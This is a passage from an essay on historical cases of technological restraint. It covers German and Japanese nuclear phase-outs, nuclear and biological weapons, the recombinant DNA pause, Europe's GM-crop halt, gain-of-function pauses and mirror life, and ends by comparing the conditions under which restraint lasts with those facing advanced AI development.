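Most of a reactor's cost is in building it, so a finished one is cheap to run. When it closes, its electricity has to come from plants that cost more to run and often burn coal or gas. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity Generation and Health*, estimated that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, almost all from air pollution, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 10 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it entirely with coal would lead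 to about 250 deaths a year. Replacing it with gas, at about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, would lead to about 30.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly records and machine learning to predict how each power plant would have run if Germany's reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution killed more people.

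A 2019 draft of the same study estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, including some 1,100 additional deaths. The total is best treated as approximate because the two versions differ. It depends on how deadly the pollution is and on the value given to each life. The European Union limits total carbon emissions from power plants, so reductions elsewhere may have offset part of the damage from those emissions. No such limit offsets the deaths from air pollution, so the conclusion that the closures caused deaths is more reliable than the exact figure.

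In Japan, higher electricity prices also led to deaths. When fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, prices rose by as much as 38 percent in the regions that had relied most on nuclear. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) compared regions in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* and estimated that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

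In a 2019 draft, the three economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities. They attribute slightly fewer deaths, 1,232, to the evacuation around Fukushima, and only one to radiation. The cities contain 28 percent of Japan's population, and the estimate leaves out air pollution, so the full toll was probably higher. But the government was also urging people to save electricity, and some people may have turned off their heating for that reason rather than because of the price.

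In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared the growth of nuclear power in different countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Growth slowed sharply in democracies and hardly at all elsewhere. They calculate that air pollution resulting from the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

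This estimate is much more speculative than the German and Japanese ones because the researchers have to assume how many reactors countries would have built over several decades and which fuels those reactors would have replaced. American electricity companies had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, years before Chernobyl, so other causes must explain much of the American decline.

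### Accidents, weapons and construction costs

The German closures would have been worthwhile if they had prevented enough accidents. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. Estimates of the damage vary widely. In 2019, the Japan Center for Economic Research estimated that the full bill for Fukushima could reach 81 trillion yen, more than $700 billion. For eight reactors, the expected cost of accidents per year would be:

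| Chance of a disaster per reactor per year | Damage of $90 billion | Damage of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.07 billion | $0.56 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.7 billion | $5.6 billion |

The benefit comes close to the estimated cost of the closures only if the damage is very high and accidents are ten times as frequent as they have been. Jarvis and his colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think the closures worthwhile. However, Germany's older reactors may have been safer or less safe than the world average, and two disasters are too few for a precise estimate.

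These sums also leave out the spread of nuclear weapons. A country with civil nuclear technology can learn skills and make materials useful for a bomb. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Ord describes how, after the Second World War, small teams made centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime project's methods. Such centrifuges make nuclear fuel cheaper, but also make a secret bomb programme easier. This danger is a reason for caution about supplying nuclear technology to new countries, but it had little bearing on whether Germany should close reactors it already had.

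Building a new reactor also differs from keeping an old one open because it requires a huge investment. The two reactors completed at Vogtle, in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. A country might save more lives by spending that much on other clean power.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* that safety rules explain only part of the increase in the cost of nuclear power in the United States. Supporters of nuclear power often blame its high cost on excessive safety rules, which would mean that fear made it expensive as well as unpopular. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from costs such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the building that contains the reactor more than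 doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations were only one of the reasons. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

Some of those costs may still be indirect effects of regulation. If a new rule forces engineers to change a design during construction, for example, workers may have to wait or redo their work. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar designs. South Korea also had safety rules, so regulating a dangerous technology doesn't have to make it much more expensive.

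### Second thoughts in 2025 and 2026

Several governments have recently changed their minds about giving up nuclear power. In February 2025, Japan dropped its goal of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law three months later. In January 2026, nearly three years after Germany closed its last reactors, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most people who voted in a referendum that August wanted to restart it, but too few took part for the result to count.

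The United States is trying to make reactors easier to build. In 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said existing rules had not kept pace with new technologies and energy needs. If looser rules make accidents more common, estimates of future risk based on past accidents will be too low.

These decisions are only weak evidence that the original closures were mistakes given what governments knew in 2011. Germany didn't know then that it would lose most of its Russian gas in 2022, or that data centres would need so much electricity. Such surprises do illustrate the option value of keeping a reactor in working order. Japan could restart some of its reactors because it had shut most of them down without dismantling them.

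### Why states built the weapons

Governments paid for nuclear weapons mainly because they feared their enemies would get them first. Scientists who had fled Europe warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By the end of the war, all five major powers had tried to develop one. At its peak, the American project employed about one in a thousand Americans.

Germany had mostly given up on building an atomic bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science. The United States, which feared a German bomb, didn't know this and spent almost all of the Manhattan Project's money afterwards. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that there would be no German bomb. Hardly anyone else left, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

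If a bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, American restraint alone would not have removed the danger. Only a German decision to stop, or an American warning that the Germans believed, would have helped. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg never told him definitely whether a nuclear reaction might get out of control.

Investing in a weapon can also help a rival build it sooner. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed detailed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and Ord concludes that the American work did a lot to accelerate the Soviet programme. The race models described earlier assume that developers keep what they learn. If a rival can steal the results, a lead provides less security, and additional spending helps both sides.

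The hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. American work on it began in 1942, partly because scientists worried that Germany might be pursuing one, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026). In October 1949, a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised the government not to develop it. But the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and President Truman announced in January 1950 that work would continue. *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a British physicist, gives this sequence. We can't tell whether the Soviet Union would have held back if Truman had, because neither country did.

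States later gave up many of the weapons they had built. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree to large cuts partly because satellites and inspectors could count missiles. But nine countries still have nuclear weapons, so each year has continued to add to the cumulative risk of nuclear war.

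### How much do reactors tell us about AI?

Studies of reactor closures are likely to find that restraint was a mistake, even when it wasn't. Replacing nuclear power with coal kills people every year, but the benefit of avoiding a disaster appears only in the rare years when one would have happened. If each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a major accident per year, a study of eight closed reactors over seven years has only about a 0.6 percent chance of including an accident that the closures prevented. Researchers therefore have to add an estimate of the accident risk to what they observe, as Jarvis and his colleagues did.

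For extinction, that estimate would dominate the result. At $10 million a life, the loss of 8 billion people comes to $80,000 trillion. Removing a risk of one in 10 million a year would then be worth $8 billion a year, which is within the range of the estimated costs of Germany's closures. It is doubtful whether the usual value of a life applies to extinction, but the comparison shows why the German result doesn't carry over to a technology that might kill everyone. The closures look bad partly because even the worst reactor accident would leave nearly everyone alive.

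The harm caused by restraint is also much better known for nuclear power than for AI. Coal plants were already running in 2011, and decades of medical research had shown how deadly their smoke was. The number of deaths from delaying AI would depend on cures that nobody has discovered yet.

Nuclear technology was also easier to control. Ord notes that competing national programmes developed the bomb, while companies and even open academic projects may develop AI and other new technologies. A government can find a nuclear power station and order its owner to close it, but withdrawing an AI model that thousands of people had downloaded would be much harder.

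The ignition check is the closest precedent for deciding whether to risk extinction, but the physicists had an unusually clear question. They knew which nuclei might fuse and how heated air loses energy, and could show that the reaction would die out even under assumptions that favored its spread. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI, because researchers can test how a model behaves but have no equations that predict what a much more capable one would do. They therefore can't say how far the more capable model would be from being dangerous.

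## Biotechnology: moratoria, funding pauses and bans

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique about two years old for combining genes from different species. The group, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, feared that a harmless gut bacterium might become dangerous if it carried toxin genes, antibiotic resistance genes or genes from a virus that causes tumours. They had no equations that could settle the question, unlike the physicists who had studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

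### Recombinant DNA

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines based on their advice. The guidelines still prohibited a few experiments and required sealed laboratories for others.

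The scientists used the time to make the work safer. One team bred a strain of bacteria that needed nutrients found only in the laboratory, so it would die if it escaped. Others tested the risk by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

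Investment grew quickly despite the rules. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was founded two months before the guidelines appeared. Its share price more than doubled within an hour when it went public in 1980, and its human insulin went on sale two years later.

The guidelines did affect how scientists made the insulin. A Harvard team that wanted to use the natural human gene had to take its experiment to a high-security British laboratory in 1978, where contamination ruined it. Genentech's partners succeeded first by assembling the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict.

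Scientists gave up little by holding back in this case, because the pause was short and they could test the danger on a small scale. The pause probably prevented little harm, since the danger turned out to be slight, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But scientists didn't know in 1974 that the danger was slight, and their caution may have prevented stricter laws. None of the several bills proposed in Congress in 1977 to regulate the research passed.

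The guidelines have lasted much longer than the fear that led to them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them after nearly 50 years. The new policy would cover all research with biohazards, including unmodified germs that cause disease in people, but would reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Between October 1998 and May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. Several governments said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling GM food and tracing it to its source. Critics feared that the crops might harm people's health or spread their genes to wild plants. Many Europeans had also stopped trusting official assurances about food after mad cow disease spread from cattle to people in the 1990s.

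European GM research shrank. A survey by the EU's research centre found that applications for field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and that 39 percent of the institutions that replied had cancelled GM projects. The end of the halt did not reverse the decline. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States because too few Europeans accepted the products.

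Farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops, which provides a rough control group. In 2016, an expert committee of America's national science academies found no convincing evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. The halt therefore seems to have prevented little harm to health. The benefits Europe gave up are harder to measure. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimate that growing five GM crops in Europe would cut greenhouse gas emissions by an amount equal to 7.5 percent of European farming's emissions. This assumes that higher yields in Europe would lead farmers elsewhere to clear less land.

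The most disputed figure concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay had lost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life. Using an option-value model, they also calculated that waiting would have been justified only if the Indian government saw a danger worth at least $199 million a year.

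The estimate assumes the rice was ready for farmers in the early 2000s. But the first version contained little of the nutrient, a much better one appeared only in 2005, and breeders then struggled to get good yields. If those problems alone would have delayed the rice for five of the ten years, and the losses were spread evenly, opposition and regulation would account for 700,000 of the 1.4 million lost years. Europe's halt was also at most an indirect cause of decisions in India. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court blocked its cultivation in 2024.

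The EU has recently relaxed its rules for gene editing, which can make small changes at chosen places in a plant's own DNA. In 2018, its highest court ruled that the strict GM law applied to edited plants. Under the new regulation, plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from ordinary breeding will count as conventional once regulators check them, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Plants with larger changes will still need a risk assessment and official approval, as will any plant engineered to tolerate weedkiller or make its own insecticide.

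The regulation took effect in July 2026, but the European Commission says its rules will apply only from July 2028, ten years after the court's decision. It covers only plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that edited farm animals and microbes still have no comparable route to market. A temporary pause can thus discourage investment for decades if no one decides in advance what evidence would end it.

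### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters of such experiments, known as gain-of-function research, hope to recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

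Bird flu researchers voluntarily halted the work for about a year, and the US government issued new rules soon afterwards, as Yandell describes in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. After these accidents, the government stopped funding experiments that October that might make flu or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, which affected 21 projects. NIH later let about half resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review process replaced it.

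Scientists disagreed enormously about the risk. In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that an infection would spread from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. For a pandemic that killed 20 million people, at $10 million a life, the expected cost of a year's work would be:

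Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure: 1/10,000 × 20 million × $10 million = $20 billion

Fouchier's figure: 1/33 billion × 20 million × $10 million ≈ $6,000

Almost any useful flu experiment is worth $6,000 a year, but no plausible one is worth $20 billion. Fouchier's figure is hard to believe because it assumes that several safeguards fail independently, when careless staff or poor management can weaken all of them at once. The three-year pause did not settle how large the risk is. The government paid for a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, which could compare experiments with one another but could not estimate the probability of a pandemic, partly because there was little data on human error.

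Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016, NIH concluded that it did not cover an American-funded project on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. After Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, concern about such studies helped bring about stricter American rules, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The viruses in those studies were only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic.

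President Trump replaced those rules before they had been in use long. In May 2025, he ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and the permanent policy followed in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could do serious harm by, for example, making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one. An independent board will review borderline projects. Scientists who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years.

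Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology argues that the categories are so broad that the ban will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should spend more on safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*).

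The projects that NIH has already stopped give the critics some support. The 2025 order paused 40 projects, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. In late November 2026, these projects were still waiting for NIH to set its own requirements (Harvard Medical School, *Immediate*). NIH has also revived a network that studies emerging diseases, but has forbidden it to look for new viruses in wild animals. Researchers say this restriction defeats the network's purpose (SEJ, *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*, 2026).

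A funder can withhold only its own money. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research, and other countries can continue the work. It also does not forbid designing a germ on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign institution or person that the government considers a security concern. How much the American pauses have lowered the risk therefore depends on how much of the work would have moved elsewhere, which nobody has measured.

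### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. American scientists had worked on them since the Second World War, and tests at sea had suggested that they could kill people over a very large area. Nixon's advisers argued that the country didn't need them, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

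The US government destroyed its stocks of biological weapons by 1973, gave part of its main weapons laboratory to cancer research and kept a programme for defence against biological attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop or keep such weapons but has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only when one of its leading scientists defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

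This is the best historical example for people who say that restraint only helps less scrupulous rivals. The Soviet Union did exploit American restraint, but the United States lost little by it. Nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and the Soviet leaders never used their biological weapons against the West. American restraint may not have been the main reason for the Soviet expansion, since Soviet officials didn't believe Nixon had kept his word. American intelligence may have encouraged their suspicion. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, it used a double agent to pass on false reports of a secret American programme.

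Suppose each of the two countries' programmes had a 0.1 percent chance per year of accidentally starting a pandemic. If one country stopped, the total risk would fall from about 0.2 to 0.1 percent. If the other then doubled its work, and its risk grew in proportion, the total would return to 0.2 percent, leaving the cautious country no safer from accidents. As in the race models, the outcome depends on how the rival responds. Inspections might have helped, but a germ-warfare laboratory is much harder to find than a missile silo because vaccine factories use similar equipment.

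### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA twists to the right. Mirror life would be an organism in which all such molecules had the opposite form. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, the blog post *Biological risk from the mirror world* estimated that doing so was decades away unless AI or another technology sped up biology. The field was small and had little funding.

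Mirror bacteria would hardly interact with natural life. Most scientists who had considered the question thought this would make them harmless, but it could make them lethal. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply in the body without setting off the usual defences. The viruses that kill natural bacteria couldn't infect it. It would still find some food, because certain nutrients are identical to their mirror images.

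In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that they could not rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and killing "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans" (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that it was safe.

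Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had hoped to build a mirror cell but gave up the plan. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have confirmed they won't pay for it. The July 2026 policy also bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But no government has banned the work by law, as Huxiu notes, and scientists disagree about whether governments should ban it at this stage.

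The warning has held up through two years of discussion. *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* describes a long search for sceptics. The most detailed doubts in that search came from David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, but after looking closely he raised his estimate of the risk from almost zero to roughly 10 percent. Another scientist, Kevin Esvelt, wrote that he had "never in my life more desperately wanted to be wrong".

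People who are worried have organised much of the discussion, so this agreement is less independent than it looks. For instance, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) is the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop on the field's risks and benefits. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which people who wrote the original warning also hold their own meetings, requested the workshop. Nor can anyone test the central claim directly without making the organism.

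Fortunately, the decision doesn't require a precise estimate. Suppose mirror bacteria would make everyone's life better by one part in a thousand, which is generous. By the reasoning behind Jones's cutoffs, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is then

0.001 / 1.001 ≈ 0.1 percent

If mirror-image molecules made without a living cell could provide nine-tenths of that benefit, the bacteria would add only the remaining tenth, and the cutoff would fall to about 0.01 percent. Manheim's estimate would still reach that cutoff if it were divided by a thousand. Mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria want work on the molecules to continue.

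*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains why it is difficult to decide which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China who builds mirror-image enzymes, argues that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that restrictions could hold back useful molecular research. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror proteins cheaply but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Some new drugs may come later or cost more if scientists don't build it, but if they do, preventing mirror life will depend more on everyone choosing not to go further.

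Preparing a defence may not be a safe alternative. According to the warning, countermeasures are feasible but probably couldn't prevent widespread harm. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a limited backup to prevention. Better detection would help in either case, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that detecting mirror organisms may now be possible.

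This is the clearest case of people forgoing a dangerous technology before it exists, but at only two years old it is too recent to show whether such restraint lasts.

### Five cases and no control group

Five examples are too few for confident conclusions about catastrophe. If Covid-19 came from wild or farmed animals, none of the five has led to a worldwide disaster. But even if each had carried a 45 percent chance of one, there would have been a 5 percent chance of getting through all of them safely:

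(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 5 percent

If the virus instead came from a laboratory, research on pathogens has already caused a catastrophe. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin, so we don't know whether one of the five cases ended in catastrophe.

The examples are also the ones people remember. Asilomar is famous partly because well-known scientists took part and the industry flourished afterwards. Researchers who quietly abandon a dangerous idea leave almost no record, and states that break a ban try to hide it. We therefore can't use a count of well-known cases to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

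Comparing a country that held back with one that didn't can help, as it does for GM crops, but the method fails for dangers that cross borders. If an American laboratory gives up risky flu research and a foreign one starts a pandemic, Americans die too. They would then seem to have gained nothing by holding back, even if doing so had halved the risk.

The record is better evidence about whether people hold back and what they give up when they do. Even on these questions, the cases differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the restraint. For example, weak demand may explain the restraint on mirror life, or the scientists' alarm may be enough by itself.

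### When does restraint last?

Four conditions seem to make restraint easier: few people can do the work, nobody can make much money from it, others can see whether it is going on, and a safer alternative provides most of the benefits. The table applies these conditions to the five cases and to AI.

| Technology | Few able to do it | Weak commercial demand | Easy to see | Safer substitute | What happened |
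|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | At first | At first | Mostly | Weakened bacteria | A seven-month pause, then rules that relaxed |
| GM crops in Europe | No, but regulators controlled sales | Among shoppers, not companies | Yes | Ordinary crops | Little planting since 1998 |
| Pathogen research | Yes | Yes | Partly | For some experiments | Pauses of one and three years, and another since 2025 |
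| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Nuclear deterrence, which was not safe | The US stopped and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Mirror life | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mirror molecules | No known attempts since 2024 |
| Advanced AI | At the frontier | No | Partly | For some uses | Proposals to slow down |

Voluntary restraint is less likely to last when more people could break it, because one of them can undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose each laboratory that could build a dangerous organism has a 1 percent chance per year of trying. With three laboratories, the chance that none tries within 30 years is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 percent. With thirty, it is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,500. Restraint on mirror life will therefore become less likely to last as cheaper synthetic biology tools let more laboratories build it, unless laws or controls on supplies replace goodwill.

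For AI, this condition holds in part. Only a few companies can afford the computing power to train the strongest models, so only a few would need to sign an agreement to slow down. But weaker laboratories catch up, and people can copy a model once its developer lets them download it. An agreement among today's leaders would gain time but would not permanently keep others from getting the technology.

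Weak commercial demand is the condition that AI most clearly fails to meet. Mirror bacteria had no customers and the biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 had no shareholders, while Anthropic sold its shares easily. In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading laboratory publicly did so. The two letters also differed in who signed them. The 1974 signatories were asking a small group of colleagues for restraint, and several could stop the experiments in their own laboratories, while most people who signed the 2023 letter had no such control.

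AI work is only partly visible to outsiders, who can detect large amounts of computing power but can't easily tell safety research from capability research.

Some narrow AI systems are already a safer substitute for more general ones. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up drug discovery, but it can't run a company or write its own successor. Jones's planner would accept most of the risk for the sake of medical benefits, and narrow systems might deliver some of those. But they wouldn't do most of the work that people now do, so a company that built only narrow systems would give up much of the market its investors are paying for.
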